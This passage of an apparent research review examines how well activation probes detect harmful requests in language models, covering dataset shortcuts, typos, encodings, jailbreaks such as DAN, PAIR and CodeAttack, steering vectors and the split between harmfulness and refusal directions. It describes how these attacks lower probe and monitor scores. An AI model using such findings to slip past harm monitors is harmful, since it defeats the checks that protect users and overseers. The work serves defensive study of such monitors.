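If easy training examples caused the collapse, more varied ones should help. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents, and several kinds of harmless text. Fomin trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

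The probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the data was split at random, but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The probes for the three other models fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920. Testing on random splits therefore overstates how well these probes generalise, though they still do far better than chance on datasets they were not trained on.

The Llama probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, compared with 15% and 42% for the two Llama-3.1-8B probes of Wang and colleagues. It flagged 42.8% of HarmBench under the same test, compared with 8% and 29%. Varied training clearly helps, although less for HarmBench. The threshold seems to be part of the remaining problem with HarmBench, since David and Fomin found an AUROC of 0.81 for that dataset on the same model and layer without any added instruction. The reading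 position also matters, since the probe flagged 65% of HarmBench when Fomin used the last formatting token before the reply.

Fomin also looked for shortcuts that probes could learn. A classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset from the activations 89% of the time, so a probe could easily learn whether a prompt resembles the malicious dataset instead of whether it is malicious. Fomin then trained a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler features. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost much of their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training.

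Removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could take their place. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets. The same caution applies to the wording view, because finding a shortcut in a probe does not show how much of the probe's failure the shortcut explains.

### Matched harmful and harmless requests

Even in varied datasets, harmful and harmless requests still differ in topic and style. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tried to hold both roughly constant. Language models drafted pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malicious software and analysing it after an attack. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand and kept 450, of which 70 formed the main test set.

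Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes for five models on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. For comparison, Schwarz trained two TF-IDF classifiers on the same 200 requests, one using words and the other using short strings of characters. Schwarz tested the probes and classifiers on AdvBench requests against harmless XSTest prompts, then on the matched pairs.

| Classifier | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched requests |
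|---|---|---|
| Activation probes, five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Character strings | 0.987 | 0.567 |

The first column is a reason for caution about earlier successes. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) also fitted directions on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, which reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 across 12 models on tests that included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation because nearly all AdvBench requests end in a full stop and most Alpaca instructions do not, so a classifier could almost separate the two by that alone. But Schwarz removed it as well, and the text-only classifiers still did almost as well as the probes. Generalising from AdvBench to XSTest evidently requires little beyond wording.

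The second column is better evidence about what the probes detect, because the harmful and harmless requests in each pair were similar in topic and form. The probes lost some of their ability but still scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. The word counter did so in 59%, which is close to guessing. Wording alone therefore cannot account for the probes' performance, even though they had trained on the same easy contrast as the text classifiers.

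With thresholds chosen on AdvBench, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the main test set but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On Llama they flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. A probe like this mostly detects dangerous subjects, though it is also somewhat sensitive to what the user wants to do.

On XSTest, however, the same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts, compared with the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found. The training data may explain some of the difference. XSTest consists mostly of questions and AdvBench of instructions, so a probe trained on AdvBench could label XSTest prompts harmless because they are phrased as questions. The two studies also used different layers, thresholds and ways of combining tokens. Neither figure reliably shows whether probes in general respond to trigger words.

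The models' activations also contained more information about harm than these probes extracted. On three of the models, Schwarz fitted another probe on about 3,000 requests in 43 categories and adjusted for directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of harm. Its AUROC on the matched requests was 0.945 to 0.974, although it had not trained on any of them. Schwarz cautions that the training data, prompt format and reading method all changed at once, so it is unclear which made the difference.

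Probes trained on matched requests did even better, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs left out of training. Matching reduced the differences in wording but did not remove them. Text-only classifiers with the same training still reached 0.908 to 0.955, and an automated judge rated the two requests as similar in form in only 72% of cases.

### Typos and other damage to words

Typos are a useful intermediate case because they damage words without hiding them from the model. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from 29 datasets, then made about three small edits to each test prompt, mostly near the end. The edits were typos from neighbouring keys, misplaced capitals and changes of punctuation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 85.4% of the edited malicious prompts, down from 97.4% before the edits. The AUROC fell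 only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993.

The details of this result point away from the wording view, although it first appears to support it. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the same probe lost only 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12 for the three edits near the end. A probe that depended mainly on vocabulary should have lost more from the typos, which altered more of the text.

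They attribute the difference to where the probe reads the activations. A typo rotates the activation at its own position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but most of the effect is gone about ten tokens later. Their probe read the last token of the user's message, close to the typos. When they added about 30 neutral tokens after the message and retrained the probe to read at the end of those, it caught 98.7% of the malicious prompts. The typos were still in the prompts, so the original drop in detection had little to do with missing vocabulary.

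Typos throughout a prompt were harder to correct for. Probes that combined all the tokens lost 3.8 to 16.8 percentage points, depending on how they combined them. A plain average did worst, perhaps because it weighted damaged and intact tokens equally.

Editing the alarming words is a more direct test. David and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu and others, who altered characters in the harmful keywords of AdvBench requests. Probe accuracy on four models fell from about 95% to about 80%. The keywords evidently mattered, but the probes still classified most requests correctly after the edits.

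Schwarz tried a stronger disguise on Qwen 2.5 32B by inserting spaces or underscores into the matched requests. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.732 with spaces and 0.721 with underscores. The model could still read the disguised text, since it picked out the harmful request in about 98% of the pairs when asked to choose.

Of these results, this one comes closest to a failed transfer on text that a model can read. But some of the loss may come from missing tokens. The insertions made every request longer than 64 tokens, and the probe used only the first 64, while the model received the whole text when choosing. The size of the loss also depended on how Schwarz combined the activations across tokens.

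None of these experiments used leetspeak, which usually breaks up tokens more than a single typo does but leaves some letters and the word order intact. The typo results suggest that a probe would still partly work on leetspeak, and that how well it worked would depend heavily on how many letters change and where the probe reads.

### Light and heavy encodings

In its simplest form, the wording view predicts that a probe's success depends on how much of the original vocabulary and phrasing remains in the tokens. This prediction often, but not always, agrees with that of the decoding view, which is that success depends on whether the model can read the text.

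| Kind of input | What remains of the wording | If the probe needs familiar wording | If the model only needs to decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed word order | every word, but not the phrasing | mostly works | works if the model recovers the order |
| A few typos | most words | works slightly less well | works |
| Leetspeak | parts of words | works partly | works if the model can read it |
| Look-alike letters, 8-billion-parameter model | almost nothing | fails | works |
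| Base64, 8-billion-parameter model | nothing | fails | fails |
| Base64, large current model | nothing | fails | works |

A failure on base64 in a small model, one of the most common tests, therefore doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Look-alike letters are a more informative test, because small models can usually decode them even though almost all the tokens are different. The simple version of the view also predicts an AUROC near 0.5 when an encoding removes all the wording, except for whatever the probe gains from surviving cues such as length.

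The probes in the study by He and colleagues did well on other languages and on five ciphers, even though the input didn't contain the original English wording. These results are hard to reconcile with this simple version of the view.

A weaker version of this view fits those results. A model that decodes a request recovers its words, and the probe may respond to those words rather than to harm. The probe would then recognise an encoded request whenever the model could decode it, which the first explanation also predicts.

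Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by encoding matched pairs of requests, checking that the model decodes both requests in each pair, and scoring them with a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. If the probe mainly detects dangerous subjects, it should separate encoded harmful requests from encoded everyday ones very well, but score no higher on the encoded pairs than the 0.70 to 0.86 that Schwarz found in plaintext. A score well below that range would suggest that decoding had restored the topic but lost some of the information about what the user wanted to do.

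## The view that different jailbreaks rely on different internal features

Encoding a request is a kind of jailbreak, and different kinds of jailbreak may change a model's activations in different ways. If they do, a probe direction that works on one kind of prompt could be of little use on another, even when the model can read both and the probe does not depend on wording.

Wei and colleagues gave a reason to expect different jailbreaks to rely on different features before researchers had compared the activations. They traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses. One is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover a kind of input that the model can understand, and they used it to explain why base64 prompts work. The other is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. A base64 prompt and a role-play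 prompt might therefore get answers for unrelated reasons.

The main evidence comes from Kirch and colleagues. Unlike the probes described so far, theirs predict whether the model will comply with a request, and all the requests in their data are harmful.

### Predicting whether a jailbreak succeeds

Kirch and colleagues rewrote 300 harmful requests using 35 attack methods, which gave 10,800 prompts including the originals. Most methods leave the request legible and add text around it, such as a role for the model to play, rules about the format of the reply, or invented earlier conversations. Others transform the request itself using ROT13, leetspeak, vowel removal, or several variants of base64, and some surround a base64 request with other instructions.

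Kirch and colleagues gave the prompts to five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used a separate language model to judge whether each reply did what the request asked. Most attempts failed. The median method worked on 2% to 10% of requests for four of the models and on 26% for Ministral-8B, which the researchers describe as lacking explicit safety training.

Kirch and colleagues trained linear probes, using logistic regression on the last token's activations, and two non-linear probes, an MLP with one hidden layer of eight units and a small transformer. They balanced the data so that half the examples were successful jailbreaks, then split it at random, with every attack method in both the training and the test set. The linear probes were right 77% to 89% of the time, and the non-linear ones did no better. So even before a model writes anything, its activations contain information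 about whether it will comply, at least for attack methods the probes were trained on.

### Leaving one attack out of training

Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, left each out of training in turn, and tested the probes on it. The same 300 requests appear under every attack, so only the attack method was new. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy on familiar attacks and each of the three probes' mean accuracy on held-out attacks.

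| Model | Linear, familiar attacks | Linear, held out | Transformer, held out | MLP, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 77% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 89% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81% | 41% | 48% | 51% |

For four of the models, the means are all under 65%, and several are close to or below the 50% that Kirch and colleagues treat as guessing. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt. They add that a universal feature may still exist, but it would have to be too complex for their probes to find.

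Ministral is the exception, possibly because it complied more often and so provided more successful jailbreaks to train on. The sizes of the test sets imply roughly 4,500 balanced training examples for Ministral and between 800 and 2,000 for the others. Training set size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen had the second-largest training set and the worst linear probe.

Few of the held-out attacks were encodings. The paper's plots number these attacks instead of naming them, but its success rates show which ones were in each model's top ten. Base64, ROT13 and the combined formats were not in the top ten for any model, so Kirch and colleagues apparently never held them out. Leetspeak was in the top ten only for Gemma, and vowel removal only for Llama-3.1. The numbering makes it impossible to tell how well the probes did on either. In the first version of the paper, which covered only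 Gemma, Kirch and colleagues named the nine held-out attacks. Leetspeak was the only encoding among them, and it worked on 16% of requests. That version plots the probes' accuracy on leetspeak but does not state the figure.

The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about base64 or ciphers. Applying its conclusion to them requires assuming that encodings differ from other jailbreaks as much as those jailbreaks differ from one another.

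### Why the probes may have failed on new attacks

A probe can predict success quite well by recognising the attack method. On Llama-3.1-8B, which cannot decode base64, two base64 variants and ROT13 were among the least successful methods. A probe that learned to predict failure for anything resembling base64 would nearly always be right about those prompts, without detecting why other attacks succeed. It would have no basis for predicting whether a new method works, so it would be accurate on familiar attacks and inaccurate on held-out ones, even if all successful jailbreaks worked in the same way.

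Kirch and colleagues raised the possibility that their probes only recognise attack methods in the first version of their paper, where they also found that the activations cluster by attack method. They responded by using the probes to adjust the models' activations. Moving the activations towards the region where a probe predicts failed attacks made the models comply less with harmful requests, and moving them away made the models comply more. A probe that only recognised attack methods would probably not have had this effect. But the requests in that test were in plaintext, so the result shows that the probes found something relevant to compliance without showing that the relevant features differ between attacks.

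The claim that the features are non-linear has mixed support. In the main experiment, adjustments based on the MLP probe had larger effects than those based on the linear probe. When Kirch and colleagues repeated the test with probes trained on a single layer, the linear probe had larger effects in both directions. The non-linear probes also had no consistent advantage on held-out attacks.

Accuracy may also be a poor measure of how well the probes transfer. The final version gives 300 test prompts for nearly every held-out attack, which is every attempt in the dataset that uses the attack. If Kirch and colleagues used them all, failures far outnumbered successes. No attack worked on more than 14% of requests for Llama-3.2-3B, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time, compared with a mean of 64% for the best probe. Accuracy would then depend mostly on whether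 prompts using an unfamiliar attack fell on the correct side of the probe's threshold. Reporting AUROC would have shown whether the probes still ranked successful attempts above failed ones.

The success rates also changed between versions. In the first version, prompts with five invented dialogues worked on 83% of requests to Gemma, more than any other method. In the final version, for unclear reasons, they are among the least successful methods on the same model.

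### Steering vectors that work across jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They tested seven models using 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. Four of the models were fairly easy to jailbreak (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). The other three were Llama models with stronger safety training.

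For each kind of jailbreak that worked well on a model, they took activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction, and subtracted the plain request's activation from that of its jailbroken version. They averaged the differences over 282 requests to get a steering vector, which describes how that kind of jailbreak shifts the activations. They then took 20 successful prompts of each kind and subtracted each vector in turn from the activations at every token. If different kinds of jailbreak had nothing in common, a vector from one kind should do little to stop another.

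The table gives the share of these prompts that still succeeded, averaged over all combinations. Without steering it would be 100%.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Random vector of the same length | Jailbreak vector with its harmfulness component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 66% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 61% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 71% | 7% |

The transfer extended to very dissimilar prompts. One vector came from requests followed by a string of optimised nonsense characters. On both Vicuna models and Qwen, it stopped every jailbreak in the test that had worked without it, including role-play, fiction and unusual output formats. On the Llama models, only two or three kinds of jailbreak worked often enough to test, but the vectors still cut the success rate to 0–18%, compared with 57–85% for random vectors.

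Ball and colleagues also found that the vectors resembled one another. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the average for each of the four main models was between 0.49 and 0.66.

To find out what the vectors shared, they computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites. On every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly against this direction. The last column of the table shows the results after they removed that component. On the Vicuna models, the remaining vector was only moderately better than a random one, so most of the shared effect seems to involve the harmfulness direction. On MPT, removing the component made hardly any difference, so the jailbreaks must have had something else in common.

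This is good evidence that the jailbreaks share an effect, but weaker evidence that they share a cause. Adding the harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless questions, including one about gardening. Subtracting a jailbreak vector that points partly opposite to the harmfulness direction adds some of that direction, so it may make a model refuse regardless of how the jailbreak worked. The steering also reduced general performance somewhat. Qwen, the model on which the vectors worked best, lost up to 16 percentage points of accuracy on a broad test of knowledge.

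How much a jailbreak reduced harmfulness did not predict well how often it worked. A persona jailbreak worked on 96% of requests to Qwen with a fairly small reduction, while one that hid the request among poetry tasks caused some of the largest reductions but worked on only 30% to 63%, depending on the model. In *Jailbreak steering generalization*, an early summary of the work, Ball and Panickssery (2024) call the evidence that different jailbreaks share a similar mechanism preliminary and say that reducing harmfulness may not be the only mechanism.

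None of this covers encoded requests. Ball and colleagues excluded base64 and ROT13 from the start. They included leetspeak and vowel removal, but these worked on less than 20% of requests to each of the four main models, too few for a useful vector. The nearest comparison is their control, a vector for translating requests into Italian, which was markedly less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those were to one another. Rewriting a request in another form may therefore not shift activations the way these jailbreaks do. However, Italian prompts also seldom got harmful answers, and an encoding that did get them might behave differently.

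### Plaintext probes on jailbroken prompts

Neither study trained a probe on plain harmful and harmless requests and then applied it to jailbreaks, but He, Xu and colleagues (2024) did so in *JailbreakLens*, using five Llama and Vicuna models. (This is not the He and colleagues group that ran the cipher experiment.) They took harmful requests from AdvBench and used GPT-4 to turn each one into a similar harmless request, for example by changing stealing personal information to protecting it. They trained three kinds of probe at every layer and tested them on successful prompts from seven kinds of jailbreak.

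On Llama-2-7B, the probes were about 99% accurate on plain requests from around the tenth layer. Their results on jailbreaks depended on the kind:

- They labelled three kinds safe at every layer. One nests the request in layers of fiction, one rewords it and places it inside another task, and one presents it as code to complete.
- They still labelled two kinds harmful at the last layers. In one, an evolutionary algorithm develops the prompt, and in the other, several language models refine it together.

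The probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe in the first ten layers, which He, Xu and colleagues interpret as deception of the model's perception of harm. But the probes were not fully accurate on plain requests at those layers, so this result may partly reflect weak probes. The differences at later layers are more informative. A plaintext probe can work on one kind of jailbreak and fail on another in the same model, so its failure on fiction is weak evidence of how it will perform on a cipher.

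These differences fit the idea that different jailbreaks affect different features, but there are other explanations. The reworded prompts may have lacked the vocabulary of AdvBench, or the probes may have responded to the coming reply instead of the harm. When He, Xu and colleagues translated the probe directions into words, two of the three probes gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" or "cannot" at the other. Among prompts with similar effects on the attention heads linked to refusal and agreement, those that the model first refused and then answered also tended to score as more harmful than those it answered at once. A probe that measured how the reply would begin should produce this pattern.

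None of the seven jailbreaks used base64 or ROT13. The code-completion prompts are probably the closest to an encoding.

### Success and harm as different targets

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different groups. Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones, while Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak. Only *JailbreakLens* trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, as transfer tests on encoded requests usually do.

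This matters most for the results from Kirch and colleagues. If a model represented all harmful requests with one direction, and jailbreaks left it unchanged, that direction would be equally active in successful and failed jailbreaks. A probe trained to predict success would not use it, just as a difference of means cancels out any component with the same average in both groups. Poor transfer between attacks would not show whether the model represents harm in a common way.

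The findings could all be true of one model. Suppose an activation has three numbers, the first of which measures harm, and the model refuses when that number is high. Jailbreaks A and B both lower it when they succeed, but A also changes the second number and B also changes the third.

| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| Harmless request | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful request, plain or with a failed jailbreak | (4, 0, 0) |
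| Successful jailbreak A | (1, 4, 0) |
| Successful jailbreak B | (1, 0, 4) |

A success probe trained on A by difference of means has the direction (1, 4, 0) − (4, 0, 0) = (−3, 4, 0). It gives successful A prompts a score of 13 and failed ones −12, so the threshold, set at the midpoint, is 0.5. Successful B prompts score −3 and failed ones −12. The probe ranks every successful B prompt above every failed one, but all of them score below the threshold, so it predicts failure for all of them and is right half the time on balanced data. This pattern resembles the results from Kirch and colleagues.

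Subtracting the same vector from a successful B prompt gives (4, −4, 4). The harm number is back at 4 and the model refuses, as in the steering experiment. Removing the harm component from the vector leaves (0, 4, 0). Subtracting this vector instead leaves the harm number at 1, so the jailbreak still works. A harmfulness probe trained on plain requests would have its threshold at a harm number of 2. It would label both successful jailbreaks safe, although they score higher than a harmless request.

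Real activations are far messier, and the example assumes the shared harm feature that is in dispute. But it shows that a probe can have low accuracy on a new attack even when harm has a common representation. To use success probes as evidence against a common representation, one would need to show that the ranking fails too.

In the data from Kirch and colleagues, a base64 request that the model cannot read counts as a failure, and so does a plain request that the model understands and refuses. In the example, their activations might be (0, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0). A success probe has to treat them alike, although they are opposites for detecting harm. If a harmfulness probe misses the base64 request, the model's inability to read it is enough to explain the miss, without supposing that base64 relies on a special feature.

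### What each side would need to show on encoded requests

Evidence that encodings rely on separate features must come from requests the model has decoded. Researchers could take two dissimilar encodings, such as look-alike letters and a letter substitution, keep only the requests that a model decodes correctly, and train a harmfulness probe on each encoding. If each probe ranked new harmful requests above harmless ones in its own encoding but did no better than chance in the other encoding and in plaintext, that would be strong evidence for separate features.

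Evidence for this view would also have to rule out character patterns, since a probe trained on encoded text can succeed by detecting them even if the model never decodes the request. One check is to train the same kind of probe on a model that cannot read the encoding. If that probe does as well, the original probe's accuracy doesn't show that the first model understood the request.

Supporters of a shared representation need to show that a probe trained only on plaintext works across several very different encodings without refitting. The cipher experiment by He, Sel and colleagues comes close to showing this. Repeating it with matched harmful and harmless requests, in encodings the model could already decode, would address the main doubts.

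Steering could provide a second kind of evidence. Researchers could subtract a vector taken from role-play jailbreaks while a model reads encoded harmful requests that it would otherwise answer, and see whether the model refuses. They would also have to test harmless requests in the same encoding. Llama-3.1-8B already refuses almost everything written in look-alike letters, so an increase in refusals alone would not show that steering had restored a judgement about harm. The increase could also come from a separate refusal direction.

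Testing whether a probe can predict the success of encoded jailbreaks requires encoded attempts that include both harmful answers and refusals. The small models that Kirch and colleagues used are poorly suited to this, because most of them almost never gave harmful answers to base64 requests. Larger current models can decode base64, so researchers could separate requests that a model misread from those it understood and refused. They could then train a success probe on ordinary jailbreaks and test how well it ranks the requests that the model decoded. A poor ranking would support the view that encoded jailbreaks rely on attack-specific features, but only a harmfulness probe on the same prompts could show whether the model still represented harm in the same way across attacks.

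## Whether the tested direction tracks harmfulness or refusal

A probe trained on plain requests may respond to how harmful a request is, to the refusal the model is about to give, or to a mixture of the two. Chat models refuse most plain harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together in the training data.

Whether a probe tracks harmfulness or refusal hardly matters for plain requests, but it can decide the result on encoded ones. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for harm and the second for refusal. Plain harmful requests give (4, 4) and harmless ones (0, 0). A difference-of-means probe then has the direction (4, 4) and a threshold of 16, halfway between the groups. Now suppose the model decodes an encoded request and represents it as fairly harmful, but will not refuse it, which gives (3, 0). Its dot product with the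 probe's direction is 12, below the threshold, so the probe labels the request harmless. A probe for harm alone would label it harmful, but a probe for refusal alone would give it the same score as a harmless request.

A failed transfer may therefore show only that the model is about to answer. Measuring both directions on the same encoded harmful request gives a clearer picture:

| Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction | Likely explanation |
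|---|---|---|
| active | active | the model recognises the harm and is about to refuse |
| active | quiet | the model recognises the harm but is about to answer |
| quiet | active | the model is refusing for another reason, such as the encoding itself |
| quiet | quiet | the model has not decoded the request, or represents its harm in some other way |

Refusal without recognition does seem to happen, as with the harmless requests in look-alike letters that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nearly always refused.

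### The refusal direction

The idea of a single refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took a difference of means at the formatting tokens between the request and the reply, then tested the resulting direction, r, by erasing it from each activation x:

x′ = x − ((x · r) / (r · r)) r

If x is (4, 3) and r is (2, 0), then x · r is 8 and r · r is 4, so the formula subtracts 2r and leaves (0, 3). Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

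These tests show that the direction controls refusal, but not whether it does so by making a request seem harmful or by triggering the refusal itself. A model asked for a cake recipe would count as refusing whether it wrongly classified the request as dangerous or simply began its reply with "Sorry".

### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal after it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these two possibilities apart. They had noticed that chat models refused fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the formatting tokens that normally follow the request. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

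They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and read activations at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the reply. At each position they found two clusters, one of harmful requests the model refused and one of harmless requests it answered. They then checked where the exceptions fell, meaning harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. All of these were plain requests without a jailbreak.

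At the last token of the request, the exceptions (harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused) were closer to requests of the same harmfulness, but at the last formatting token they were closer to requests that got the same response. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers the neighbouring positions, and only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model.

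Zhao and colleagues point out that the clusters might instead mean that the activations at the last formatting token also represent harm, but sometimes wrongly. The model would then answer a harmful request because those activations represent it as harmless. The researchers used steering to rule this out.

### What steering along each direction does

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 on Llama 2. But adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them, so we can't tell the two apart from refusals alone.

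They therefore followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. To answer correctly, the model has to use an agreeable word for harmful requests and a word that resembles a refusal for harmless ones.

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
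|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction reversed the answer both ways, while the refusal direction produced "No" for both kinds of request. This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, and that the harmfulness direction, which comes from the end of the request, affects the model's answers about harm.

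The task gives weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' other conclusion, that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. For a harmless request, "No" is both the correct answer and a word of the kind the refusal direction promotes, so the model would answer "No" whether or not its judgement changed. For a harmful request, the refusal direction did change the answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the direction triggering words of refusal, which is plausible, but a real change of judgement could produce the same result.

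Zhao and colleagues found further evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. The models no longer refused, but the harmfulness signal was largely unchanged.

The distinction between the two positions is harder to apply to encoded requests. The last token of the request may be a fragment of ciphertext or part of the wrapper, and the model may still be decoding the request when it reaches the formatting tokens. Information about harm might then first appear at the formatting tokens, where refusal dominates for plaintext requests.

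### Jailbreaks that lower refusal but not harmfulness

Zhao and colleagues also measured both signals on three families of jailbreak: optimised strings of characters added to the request, persuasive arguments, and prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some jailbreaks. Persuasion is probably the clearest case. Latent Guard, their monitor based on the harmfulness clusters, caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

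The study shows that a model can answer a request it still represents as harmful. None of the three families was an encoding, so applying this finding to base64 or a cipher is an extrapolation.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a closer case, a jailbreak that disguises the request as code. The researchers computed the two directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless plain requests, then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak along them. They also computed separate directions for the first 32 tokens of the reply. The table gives the results at a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

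| Jailbreak | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | high | low | high |
| PAIR, in which another model rewords the request | low | high | high |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | low | low | moderate |

A probe applied before the reply would miss the harm in CodeAttack prompts with either direction. One explanation is that the model had not yet extracted the request from the code, which fits the moderate signal during the reply. But Chua and colleagues compared these prompts with ordinary harmless requests, not with harmless requests in the same code format, so the format may account for part of the difference.

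The refusal direction was active on PAIR prompts that the model went on to answer, so at that layer it evidently does not reliably predict the model's final decision. The low harmfulness signal is also hard to interpret, because rewording may have made the requests milder or removed familiar vocabulary. Ball and colleagues likewise found that jailbreaks differ in how much they reduce harmfulness.

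On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in layers 20 to 28. A probe on a middle layer may therefore measure both harmfulness and refusal, even if it reads the last token of the request.

Training can also make the harmfulness and refusal directions activate together. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to activate both on harmful requests, which cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Whether an encoded request activates the refusal direction could therefore depend on how developers trained the model.

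### A stricter test on fifteen models

A score can correlate with a model's refusals simply because some requests look worse than others to every model. Mishra and colleagues dealt with this by comparing models in pairs and using only the prompts that exactly one of the two refused. For models A and B, their statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

where π(A) is the AUROC with which A's score ranks the prompts A refused above those it answered, and π(B) is the same for B. If both models gave every prompt the same score, the score could not follow both sets of refusals, because A answers whatever B refuses. A π(A) of 0.7 would then mean a π(B) of 0.3, and Π would be 0. A positive value means that each model's score tends to follow its own decisions.

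For Latent Guard, the median Π was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last formatting token, while the probability that a model begins its reply with a word of refusal had a Π of 0.45. This supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues found and extends it to many more models. However, the test can't detect any part of a refusal decision that all the models share.

In the first 40% of the layers, Latent Guard's score at the formatting token was about as independent of whether the model refused as its score at the end of the request. The link between the formatting token's score and refusal appeared at about the middle of the model and grew stronger in later layers.

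The harmfulness signal was much less useful for detection. On reworded requests, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62 at the last token of the request and 0.78 at the last formatting token. Researchers who choose the token position with the best detection score are therefore likely to measure refusal. This may be why Fomin's probe detected more HarmBench requests at the last formatting token than at the end of the user's message.

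Mishra and colleagues also found that persuasive framing lowered Latent Guard's AUROC in all 15 models, by between 0.10 and 0.37. This casts doubt on the idea that persuasion leaves the harmfulness signal intact. The two studies are partly compatible, because Zhao and colleagues counted the persuasion prompts that stayed above a threshold, and a score can fall a long way without crossing it. But persuasion is a weaker example of harmfulness without refusal than it first appeared.

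Slang, dialect, misspellings and other surface changes had a smaller effect. They lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08 when it had 100 training examples of each class, and by 0.02 when it had 2,000. The test set contained no ciphers or base64.

### One harm direction or several

Relying on a single plaintext probe means assuming that harm has roughly one direction. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A probe trained on one mix of harms could therefore miss others, whether or not the requests are encoded.

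In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. Each probe learned to separate 10 harmful prompts from 10 everyday instructions in Alpaca.

The 55 directions that Shah and colleagues found were almost the same. They used singular value decomposition, which shows how many independent directions are needed to describe a set of vectors. At every layer except the second to last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length. The model may represent many harms alike, or the similarity may come from the choice of harmless prompts. All the probes apparently used the same ten harmless prompts, so anything distinctive about them, including their phrasing, would have pushed all 55 directions the same way.

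The evidence for more than one direction comes from new probes that Shah and colleagues trained after erasing each original probe's direction from the activations, using the formula given above for refusal. The new probes were also highly accurate, so the first direction did not contain all the information that separates the prompts. The remaining information may concern other aspects of harm, but with 20 prompts per probe it could easily be an unrelated difference. The original probes were about 90% accurate on familiar data, but when combined into one classifier they averaged only 65% on HarmBench requests and maths problems.

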